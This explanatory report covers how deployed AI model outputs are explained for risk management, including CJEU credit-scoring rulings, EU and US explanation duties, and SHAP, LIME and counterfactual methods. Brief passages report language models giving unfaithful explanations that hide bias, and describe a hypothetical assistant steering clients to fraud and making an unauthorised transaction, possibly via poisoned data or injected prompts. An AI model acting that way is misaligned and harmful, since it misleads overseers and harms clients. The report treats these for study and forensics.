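# Explaining the outputs of deployed AI models for risk management, and the limits of current techniques

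## What it means to explain a deployed model's output

Explaining an AI model's output means telling someone why the model produced that output from a given input. Researchers have worked on this problem since at least the 1980s, mostly under the name explainable AI. Organisations that use models in lending, recruitment, medicine and customer service now need these explanations because without them it is hard to tell whether a refusal, ranking or answer came from an error, from bias or from personal data that should not have influenced it. Researchers have not agreed on a common method. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, describes a field so fragmented that its members rely on surveys of surveys and do not even agree on what would make an explanation correct. Some of the confusion arises because "why did the model do that?" can mean several different questions, and a technique that answers one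 can be useless for the others.

*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerns a woman, called OQ in the court papers, who was refused a loan. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency that sells lenders scores estimating how likely consumers are to repay. SCHUFA groups each person with others who have comparable characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group has. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and outlined its method in broad terms, but it withheld the inputs and their weights, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the actual lending decisions. The German court that referred the case saw that this arrangement could leave a gap, because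 EU data protection law can entitle a person to the withheld information, but the lender did not have it either and so could not have supplied it.

Many organisations that use AI are in that lender's position. The provider, here SCHUFA, builds or supplies a model, and the deployer, here the lender, uses it on real cases. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers and the deployer reaches it over a network, so the deployer sees the inputs and outputs but usually nothing in between. An inference is one run of a trained model on one input, producing one output.

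### Five questions about one refusal

OQ would probably have asked first which inputs mattered. A feature attribution addresses that question by assigning each input a share of responsibility for the output. The inputs are facts such as payment history for a credit score, or pieces of text for a language model. One simple way to calculate the shares is to delete or mask one input at a time and measure how much the output changes. Sun (2026) lists this method among several others in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

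She might have cared more about what would have reversed the refusal. That calls for a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the output. SCHUFA's newer score shows how this differs from an attribution, because its arithmetic is open. SCHUFA describes a scale from 100 to 999 on which points from twelve criteria are added together. The law firm PwC Legal reports that a consumer with no payment disruptions, such as defaults or insolvency filings, gets 264 points for that alone. Suppose, with invented figures for the rest, that an applicant gets none of those 264 points because of a recorded default and scores 560, while the lender requires 600. The attribution for the default is a loss of 264 points, but there are many counterfactuals. A clean record would have been enough, and so would 40 more points from any mix of the other criteria. *Onto-Epistemological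 Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) treats this as a general difficulty, since one can always produce arbitrarily many counterfactuals for the same decision and somebody has to choose among them.

A counterfactual about the model is also not enough to advise an applicant, because acting to change one input can change others. An applicant who closes a credit card to gain points on one criterion may lose points on another. Karimi argues that complete answers to explanatory questions require a causal model of the system concerned. When the question is what an applicant should do, that system includes her finances, and lenders seldom have a causal model of those.

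The bank's own validators would want to know what the model computed between input and output. If the model performs only twelve additions, its formula is the explanation. A neural network can produce billions of intermediate numbers, and someone has to work out what they represent before a record of them is useful.

Even an open formula does not explain why its weights are what they are. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, describes people whose rating fell from very good or excellent to good, acceptable or sufficient under the new score, though their finances and payment behaviour had not changed. One of them found the drop neither transparent nor justified. These complaints do not measure how common the experience is, but they show that a consumer can add up the points and still not learn why the agency now values the same history less. The reasons are in the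 data and design choices behind the model. For that reason, NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, encourages organisations to keep track of where training data came from and to support tracing decisions back to parts of it.

The old scores are also still in use. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, about 25 percent of the companies that used its industry scores had moved to the new score, and SCHUFA expected about half of its customers to use it by the end of 2026. A consumer may therefore be studying the open score when the lender's decision was based on one of the older, closed scores.

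The last question is what the rest of the system contributed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which combines one or more models with other components. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system. In the lending example, the other components include the cut-off and any human reviewer. The applicant with 560 points would pass at a lender whose cut-off is 550, even with the same model. A chatbot's other components include the deployer's standing instructions, documents that the software retrieves, filters, and tools that the model can operate. If a retrieved page gives the wrong price and the chatbot repeats it, an explanation confined to the model misses the fault. Karimi sorts explanatory questions into those about data, the model and the decision, but a deployed system also needs a separate category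 for these other components.

People do not easily notice when an explanation answers a different question from the one they are asking. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) trained a small neural network on a standard credit dataset and interviewed nine people about three explanations of its results: an attribution, a counterfactual, and a curve showing how the score changes as one input varies. Participants generally read each explanation correctly, but when asked for something it did not contain, they often made up an answer without realising it. For instance, they treated features of the curve as evidence of how important an input was. Giving them further explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct the mistake. In an online follow-up with 316 people, participants were significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions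 when a chatbot first stated what the explanation could not establish and then supplied one that could.

### How a model produces an output

A simple scoring model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In logistic regression, a long-established version, a further function turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

Here the x's are the applicant's data, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the records of past borrowers as closely as possible. In more complex scoring models, including neural networks and large collections of decision trees, the effect of one input can depend on the values of others, so an investigator can't determine what an input did from any single weight. Once trained, a scoring model normally returns the same number for the same data.

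A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. Those numbers pass through many layers of calculation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose central operation is attention. At each layer, attention updates each token's numbers using a weighted mix of the numbers for the tokens before it. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) sets out the algebra. The numbers computed at each layer are the model's activations. They differ with every prompt and usually disappear after the run, whereas the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed until someone trains it again.

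The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

The temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. Because this draw, called sampling, is random, the same prompt can produce different answers. A harmful reply under investigation may be a rare draw, so a single harmless rerun proves very little.

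Many current models also write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers train them to do this because it improves results on hard problems. The model generates this text, called a chain of thought, in the same way as the rest of its output. Later tokens depend on it, so it can shape the answer. However, the model's activations can carry influences that the chain of thought never mentions.

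### Words that people confuse

All the questions about the refused loan concern one output, so they call for a local explanation. A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over a whole group of inputs, for instance that payment history matters more than any other input across all applicants. An input that hardly matters on average may still decide a particular case. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) treats the scope of an explanation as one of several design choices to be matched to the person who needs it. The others are which aspect of the model to explain, how much internal access is required and what resources are needed.

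Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing it is to a person. Sun distinguishes both from utility, which is whether the explanation helps someone achieve a goal, such as deciding when to rely on the model. The danger is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, compared the factors that language models cited for their answers with the factors that changed the answers when altered. In one task, the explanations hid the influence of social bias. In another, on medical questions, they misstated which evidence had influenced the answers. Completeness does not solve this problem, because handing over the entire model and its training data would leave nothing out, but no recipient could understand it.

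NIST draws a different three-way distinction, which risk managers will often meet. Transparency concerns what happened in the system, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it reached that decision and what the output means to the user in context. Applied to OQ, transparency would cover the use of a SCHUFA score in the decision and the data on which the score was based. Explainability would cover how the system turned that data into a score, and interpretability would cover what the score means for someone seeking this particular loan.

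Researchers use the same words differently. Atakishiyev and colleagues report that some treat interpretability and explainability as synonyms. In the traditional usage, they write, interpretability is the extent to which a person can follow a model's inner workings without further processing, and explainability comes from secondary methods used when the model is too complex for that. Bengio and colleagues also tie interpretability to inner workings. So a supplier that promises "interpretability" may be offering either a plain statement of what a score means or a view inside the network, and a buyer should get the intended meaning in writing. NIST's wording may also change, because its framework is under revision, according to the *Measure* page of its accompanying playbook.

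### What each party can see

The explanations someone can produce depend on their access to the model. Black-box access lets them see only inputs and outputs, while white-box access adds the weights and internal activity. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes varying degrees of grey-box access between the two, and uses "outside-the-box" for information about how the developer built and deployed the system. Four levels of access matter most in practice.

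| Access | What the investigator sees | Explanations it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | Inputs sent and results returned | Attributions and counterfactuals from changing the input and rerunning; written reasoning, if the provider shows it |
| Output with probabilities | Also the probabilities of possible results or next tokens | The same, measured more finely: a shift in the odds shows up even when the answer stays the same |
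| Open weights | Weights and activations, on the investigator's own machines | Also explanations from internal activity, and controlled reruns; usually no tracing to training data |
| Provider's internal access | Also training data, methods, model versions and internal test results | Also explanations that trace an output to training data or design decisions |

Open weights help explain a hosted model only if they belong to the version the provider is serving. Some writers include training data in white-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it separately, so an auditor's claim to have had "full access" needs checking.

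*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, which lets an auditor query a system from the outside, should be the minimum for any audit. An auditor can put the same question to an AI system repeatedly, which nobody could do with a company's human recruiters, and the results come from the system itself. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful but think they are far from enough. There are too many possible inputs to cover, an outsider cannot separate a filter's effect from the model's, and a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. Both positions can be right because they concern different questions. Queries can show that changing an applicant's postcode changes the score, but not which training records caused this.

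*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical incident involving a language model. A financial advice firm deploys another company's assistant, which begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted document in the retrieval store, an instruction an attacker inserted into the prompt, a model update, or weak controls on the transaction tool. The firm has the logs, prompts, retrieved documents and records of tool use, so it can replay the parts it controls and may find a corrupted document, but it cannot inspect the model. The provider can inspect the model and test whether the training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator with access only to the outputs has to experiment on the system or build an imitation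 of it, and its conclusion deserves less confidence.

They consider the firm's position the most common one, but the firm can lose its advantage over the regulator as time passes. Retrieval stores change, and a provider can update a hosted model without notice, after which a rerun tests a different model from the one that caused the harm. The full text that the model received, including instructions and retrieved passages, often survives only if someone stores it. A deployer that may later have to explain an output therefore needs to save that text, the sampling settings and the model version when the model produces the output.

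## Finding out which explanation is required, and who must receive it

The explanation an organisation must produce depends on the applicable law and on who is asking. A refused applicant can usually demand reasons for that decision. An employee who uses the model needs to know how to read its outputs, a validator needs evidence about the model as a whole, and a supervisor may ask for material that the organisation shows to nobody else. Some of the rules behind these demands are binding law, others are voluntary guidance, and several will not apply until 2027.

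### What an affected person can demand in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since May 2018. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The right covers decisions under Article 22, which a computer makes without real human involvement and which have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to process the personal data, must answer a request for this information, normally within one month.

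For years lawyers disagreed about whether a general description of the system would be enough. The CJEU settled much of that dispute on 27 February 2025 in CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused CK a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. She wanted to know how the agency had reached that result. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to tell her, and when the agency appealed, a federal court found that it had infringed Article 15(1)(h). The agency still added nothing of substance, although the score information it had disclosed to her pointed to good credit and so made the refusal harder to understand. The Vienna city authority responsible for enforcing the federal court's decision declined to act because it thought the agency had done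 enough. CK challenged that refusal before the Vienna administrative court, which referred the case to the CJEU.

The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her personal data to arrive at her credit profile, so a general account of how credit scoring works is not enough. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, which rules out a complex formula or algorithm, or a detailed description of every step in the calculation. A company must explain its method even when the method is complex. The Court based this standard on the GDPR right to contest an automated decision, which people cannot exercise effectively without understanding which of their data the company used and how.

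The CJEU suggested in its judgment that it might be sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not use that term and left the Vienna court to decide what would be sufficient in her case. It also did not say how a company should choose among the many counterfactuals that could explain one refusal. A company that sends only a convenient one and omits other data that strongly affected the decision would be taking a risk, because the person is still entitled to an explanation of the procedure the company actually applied.

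The case also concerned an Austrian rule that generally excluded access where it would endanger a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket exclusion. A credit scorer can therefore no longer settle a request by citing trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did with OQ's. If a company wants to withhold information because it is a trade secret or includes other people's personal data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

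OQ's case dealt with SCHUFA's other defence, that its customers made the decisions. On 7 December 2023 the CJEU ruled (C-634/21) that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The scorer must then provide the explanation. The same reasoning could apply to a company that ranks job applicants for employers who largely follow its ranking.

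The GDPR's right of access applies to the controller of personal data, so it does not reach every supplier of a hosted model. A provider that processes the data only on the deployer's instructions is usually a "processor". The deployer, as controller, then owes an explanation of a decision that came partly from a model it cannot inspect. It needs a contract that obliges the provider to help, and it should negotiate that contract before anyone makes a request.

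Article 22 also doesn't apply where an employee really does reconsider each case, because the decision is then not fully automated. The revised Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), whose rules EU countries have had to apply since 20 November 2026, partly fills this gap for consumer loans. Under Article 18, a consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the creditworthiness assessment whenever that assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person took the final decision. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the outcome. Someone in OQ's position, refused a loan based on a bought-in score, may therefore be able to seek an explanation from both the lender, under the directive, and the scorer, under the GDPR.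 Consumers rely on the national law that implements the directive, so a lender operating in several countries has to check each country's law.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a further right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those for credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly and meaningfully explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This requires less explanation of the model than the GDPR does. An employer might comply by telling an applicant that the software ranked them 40th, that recruiters read only the top 30 applications, and which qualifications counted most. Article 86 applies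 only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so it will probably be used mainly when a human decides with help from AI and no special law such as the credit directive applies.

It is uncertain whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, together with most of the rules on high-risk systems. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the high-risk rules in Chapter III of the Act, until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Article 86 is in a later chapter that is not postponed, but it depends on the classification of high-risk systems in Chapter III. A deployer can reasonably plan for December 2027, but it would be unwise to reject a request before then solely because of the date.

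These rights all concern significant decisions about a person. A customer who gets a wrong answer about delivery times from a shop's chatbot has no comparable right to learn why the model gave it. Organisations investigate such outputs for their own reasons, or because a contract or a safety duty requires it.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders must give a shorter explanation, but the rules are more exact about what counts as a reason. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. It normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to do so. It cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal policies. These decades-old rules apply to any method of deciding,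 so a lender that uses a neural network must meet the same requirements as one that uses a table of points.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered, and a lender that relied on a scoring system cannot leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the person, so "length of residence" is acceptable even though "too short a period of residence" would be more informative. US law therefore requires the top-ranked factors in a feature attribution but not a counterfactual, and an applicant may learn which factor counted against them without learning how much it would have to change.

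The commentary even describes how a lender can pick the reasons from a scoring system. One acceptable method is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and to report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Another is to compare them with the average for all applicants. These can give different answers. Take an applicant, with invented figures, who gets 20 points for payment history and 30 for length of employment:

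| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 60 | 40 | 65 | 45 |
| Length of employment | 30 | 45 | 15 | 80 | 50 |

For the same model and applicant, payment history comes first under one method and length of employment comes first under the other. Either order would be acceptable, so a validator who checks these notices has to know which comparison group the lender used.

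If the lender relied on a credit score from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them was the number of recent credit enquiries. Those factors explain the bureau's score. According to the Regulation B commentary, they do not replace the reasons for the lender's own decision, which may also have depended on income or the size of the loan.

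### What the people operating a system need

A loan officer or recruiter who is given a score has to decide whether to follow it, and applicants' rights do little to help with that decision. The AI Act addresses this by placing duties on the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. These duties mostly concern how the system works in general, and are meant to enable a trained person to interpret a particular output.

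Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. The instructions must also describe any features that help to explain an output, but only "where applicable", so the Act does not require every high-risk system to generate an explanation for every result. Article 14 adds that the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They also need to stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

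Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to log events automatically, so that people can later identify dangerous situations and monitor how the system operates. Under Article 26, the deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, follow the instructions for use, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. It must also tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. For a system built on a language model, the general logging duty does not specify whether the logs must hold everything a later investigation would need, so the deployer has to settle that with its provider.

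Under the timetable agreed in May, none of these four articles applies yet in December 2026. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. A buyer choosing a scoring or recruitment system now may therefore have to obtain by contract the information that Article 13 will eventually require.

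### What validators and auditors should look for

Many organisations take their non-legal requirements from NIST's voluntary risk management framework. MEASURE 2.9 of the framework calls for an organisation to explain, validate and document its model, and to interpret the model's output in context. An organisation that adopts the framework does this for its own governance and gives nobody outside it a right to the results. NIST's accompanying playbook suggests using a model that is explainable by design where possible, such as a decision tree or a rule-based model. Otherwise, the organisation can use separate explanation methods, which it should test before deployment with users and with people the system may affect.

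Since an explanation may not accurately summarise a complex system, the playbook recommends testing it for fidelity (whether it matches the model's behaviour), consistency, robustness and resistance to manipulation. However, it sets no passing mark for any of these tests. NIST suggests that organisations document what level of explainability the system's purpose requires, so each organisation sets its own standard. An auditor can check whether an organisation wrote down a sensible standard and met it, but can learn very little from a bare statement that the organisation "complies with MEASURE 2.9".

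For generative AI, a companion profile from NIST, numbered AI 600-1 and published in July 2024, is more specific about methods. Suggested action MS-2.9-001 is to apply explanation techniques and document the results, and it lists five kinds:

- analysis of embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words or passages
- counterfactual prompts, where the tester changes part of the prompt and compares the answers
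- gradient-based attributions, which use the model's internal mathematics to estimate how sensitive the output is to each piece of the input
- surrogate models, which are simpler models that someone trains to imitate the original
- occlusion or term reduction, which is the masking method described earlier

These are examples, so a deployer need not use all five. A customer of a hosted model can try counterfactual prompts and occlusion, and sometimes a surrogate, but calculating gradients requires the model's weights. The profile connects this action to the risk of "confabulation", its term for confidently stated false content. Elsewhere it recommends explanation methods for checking that a system's decisions fit their intended purpose, and for ongoing monitoring of models that a developer has built on. It also advises reviewing the model cards and system cards of third-party models, which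 buyers without access to the weights will often depend on.

NIST is still revising the framework. The notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) refers to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, but not to explanation. The wording of MEASURE 2.9 is still current, but an organisation that writes it into a contract should name the framework version.

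NIST is also preparing a voluntary standard for public documentation. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides templates for describing datasets and models, including predictive models and large language models. NIST took comments on the draft until 16 September 2026 and plans to submit the finished text to the private-sector committee that represents the US in international AI standards work. The documentation would describe a model as a whole, so it could not explain a particular output. It would also cover only the model's architecture and parameters, because Amironesei and Dunietz consider documentation of complete systems less mature. It would therefore leave out a filter that blocks or alters a chatbot's replies.

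Banks have longer experience with this kind of checking, which they call model risk management. From 2011 the main US text was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as letter SR 26-2, but many policies and vendor documents still cite SR 11-7, and NIST's playbook lists it as a reference. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists what else the agencies withdrew, including 1997 guidance on how examiners should review credit scoring models. According to *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, the 1997 guidance had an appendix on compliance issues in credit scoring.

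The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. It describes validation as an assessment of a model's design, its results against real outcomes, and its performance over time. It also says that people with enough expertise, independence and standing should be able to challenge the model and get it changed. Explanation is only a small part of this. To judge whether a model's design is sound, validators may evaluate the theory behind it, but for some models the agencies consider "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" more practical. A bank could therefore validate a complex model by comparing it with others, without explaining any individual output, but Regulation B would still require it to give reasons to each applicant it refused.

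The agencies accept that a vendor may not share the code, data or methodology behind a model it sells to a bank, but they say that the same principles apply. Sound practice is for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to monitor the results itself. They largely leave it to the bank to work out how to do this when the vendor refuses to share information. In practice, the bank will have to test the outputs, rely on contract terms or choose another vendor.

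The Federal Reserve states that failing to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism, although supervisors may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce text) because the agencies regard them as new and fast-changing. In April, the agencies said they planned to ask for information on managing the risks of AI models, including these kinds. Until they issue something further, US banks have interagency guidance for a neural network that produces credit scores, but not for a chatbot that discusses those scores with customers.

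Canada has taken a broader approach. Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), covers federally regulated banks and insurers and takes effect on 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning methods and does not exclude generative AI, and the guideline also covers third-party models. OSFI expects institutions to consider explainability when managing a model's risk, and to scrutinize riskier models more closely. As in the US guidance, the explanation goes to the institution's own reviewers and managers, and customers gain no new right to one. An institution that buys a model now, in December 2026, for several years of use will have to run it under these expectations once the guideline takes effect.

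### What a supervisor can ask for

Supervisors want to know whether an organisation controls its models, so they may need to see more than an affected person would. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, for example, data protection authorities and courts in the EU receive the material that a company claims is secret. US bank examiners can already look into how a bank operates. Since November 2026, examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, have also had a document on what to consider when a bank uses AI.

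The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, is about ordinary AI, despite its title. A presidential order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now. Anyone searching for US government rules on AI will need both terms.

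The document partly fills the gap that the April guidance left. The OCC (2026) says in a footnote that the framework is mainly relevant to generative and agentic AI, while the principles in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), its bulletin on the April guidance, continue to apply to other models. Examiners are to give more weight to the consequences of a failure, the degree of human oversight and how much authority the bank has given the system than to technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft text. On this view, using a model is not high-risk just because nobody can explain it.

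The OCC's framework does list explainability as one of several factors a bank could consider when classifying a use. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) also notes that, in a passage on compliance, the OCC recognises that the complexity and opacity of these systems can make outcomes harder to explain. Using AI does not change a bank's existing legal duties. The law firm stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks, but it shows them what examiners may ask about.

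NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the campaign group Better Markets accuses the OCC of ignoring fair-lending risks where algorithms deny credit without clear reasons. Regulation B still requires banks to give specific reasons for a denial, so the OCC's framework has not removed that protection. The criticism is stronger as a point about enforcement, because applicants can rarely tell whether the reasons in a letter are the real ones. An examiner could find out by comparing a sample of letters with the model's behaviour, but is less likely to do so if the framework barely covers the subject.

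The table below sorts these rules by the person who receives the explanation.

| Addressee | Who owes it, and about what | Standard | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | The controller, including a scorer whose score others follow, or the lender; one decision | EU: an intelligible account of the procedure actually applied to the person's data. US: specific principal reasons | GDPR and US credit law in force; Consumer Credit Directive applies since 20 November 2026; AI Act Article 86 uncertain until December 2027 |
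| Operator | The provider of a high-risk system, and the deployer as employer; how the system works and how to read its outputs | Enough to interpret an output correctly and to override it | AI Act Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| Validator or auditor | The organisation's developers and vendors; mainly the whole model | Evidence of sound design, known limits and tested explanations; no fixed pass mark | NIST framework and US guidance voluntary; Canada's E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027 |
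| Supervisor | The controller or the bank; disputed material, or controls over each use of AI | Enough for an authority to weigh secrecy against access, or for an examiner to judge the controls | Dun & Bradstreet ruling binding; OCC framework in use by examiners but not binding on banks |

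## Explaining a score from a predictive model

SHAP, LIME and counterfactual search are three common ways to explain a predictive model's score, such as a loan applicant's probability of default. All three can work by changing the facts about the applicant, sending the changed versions to the model and comparing the results, so an organisation can use them on a hosted model. However, they summarise the results differently, so two correct explanations of the same refusal can lead to different advice.

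An invented example shows how. A lender refuses anyone whose predicted default risk is above 0.25. One applicant has a low income and a missed payment, and the model returns these risks:

| Facts | Predicted default risk |
|---|---|
| Neither (the baseline) | 0.10 |
| Low income only | 0.16 |
| Missed payment only | 0.22 |
| Both (the applicant) | 0.40 |

Separately, the two facts raise the score by 0.06 and 0.12. Together they raise it by 0.30, so the extra 0.12 comes from the combination, and an attribution has to divide that extra amount between the two facts.

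### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used it as the basis of SHAP, which treats the inputs as participants and the score as the proceeds. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

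Here F is the set of all n inputs, S is any group of them that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output expected when only the inputs in S are known. The second bracket is the change in expected output when input i is added to S. The first bracket is a weight that makes every order of revealing the inputs count equally.

Two facts can be added in only two orders. If low income comes first, it adds 0.06 and the missed payment then adds 0.24. If the missed payment comes first, it adds 0.12 and low income then adds 0.18. The average for low income is (0.06 + 0.18) / 2 = 0.12, and the average for the missed payment is (0.24 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.18. These shares add up to 0.30, the whole gap between the applicant and the baseline.

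Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up shares in this way, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the shares sum to the difference between the score and the baseline, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much in every combination. This is the main argument for SHAP over less principled attributions. The proof does not specify how to calculate v(S), which is much of the practical difficulty because most models cannot process an application with blanks in it.

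Kernel SHAP, the version that works on any model, gets around this by borrowing values from other people:

1. Choose a background set of cases, such as 100 past applicants.
2. Pick a group of the applicant's facts to keep, and fill in the rest from the background cases.
3. Send these composite applications to the model and average the scores.
4. Repeat for many groups, then fit a weighted linear regression to the averages. A group of k facts gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n,k) × k × (n − k)], where C(n,k) is the number of groups of that size. With these weights, the coefficients are the Shapley values.

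Filling in values this way treats the inputs as independent, so it can create impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of employment. It also takes many queries. A model with 24 inputs has almost 17 million possible groups of inputs, so in practice the software samples them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) used 500 sampled groups and 100 background cases, or about 50,000 altered inputs for one explanation.

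To use SHAP on a hosted model, a deployer needs a numerical score, suitable background data and permission to send many queries. If the service returns only "approve" or "refuse", SHAP can divide only that yes-or-no result among the inputs. Faster versions need more access. *AcME* (2021), which proposes another explanation method, notes that TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP use the internal structure of decision trees and neural networks. The provider would have to run these versions and pass on the shares, the background set and the units. The units matter because TreeSHAP often divides up log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and a share of 0.3 in those units is not 30 percentage points of risk.

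The deployer should also explain the whole system that made the decision. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit system from five models and a small network that combines their outputs. They treated the system as a single function and explained its final output. A lender that adjusts a supplier's score can explain the adjusted score the same way.

### LIME

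LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model around one case and reads the explanation from it. The software makes randomly altered copies of the application, collects the model's score for each, and gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original. It then finds the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the real model's score for copy z, π(z) is the weight of that copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Usually g is a weighted sum, and its weights are the explanation.

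Suppose LIME gives full weight to the applicant's own case, half weight to each copy with one fact changed, and a quarter to the copy with both changed. Without the penalty, the best-fitting sum gives 0.14 to low income and 0.20 to the missed payment. These add up to 0.34, more than the actual gap of 0.30, and the simple model predicts a risk of about 0.39 for the applicant instead of 0.40. If all four cases had equal weight, the coefficients would be 0.12 and 0.18, the same as the Shapley values in this small example. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb. Kernel SHAP is essentially the same regression with weights derived from Shapley's rule.

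LIME needs the same numerical scores as Kernel SHAP, but often far fewer of them. Bilodeau and colleagues used 100 altered copies per case. Because the copies are random, a second run can give a different explanation. A lender that keeps LIME results as evidence should therefore also keep the random seed and the settings.

### Counterfactual search

Counterfactual search looks for a changed application that gets a different decision:

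1. Set the target, here a risk of 0.25 or less.
2. Decide which facts may change and by how much. Income may rise, for example, but age may not fall.
3. Generate changed applications, send them to the model and keep those that reach the target.
4. Choose among them, usually by preferring small or feasible changes.

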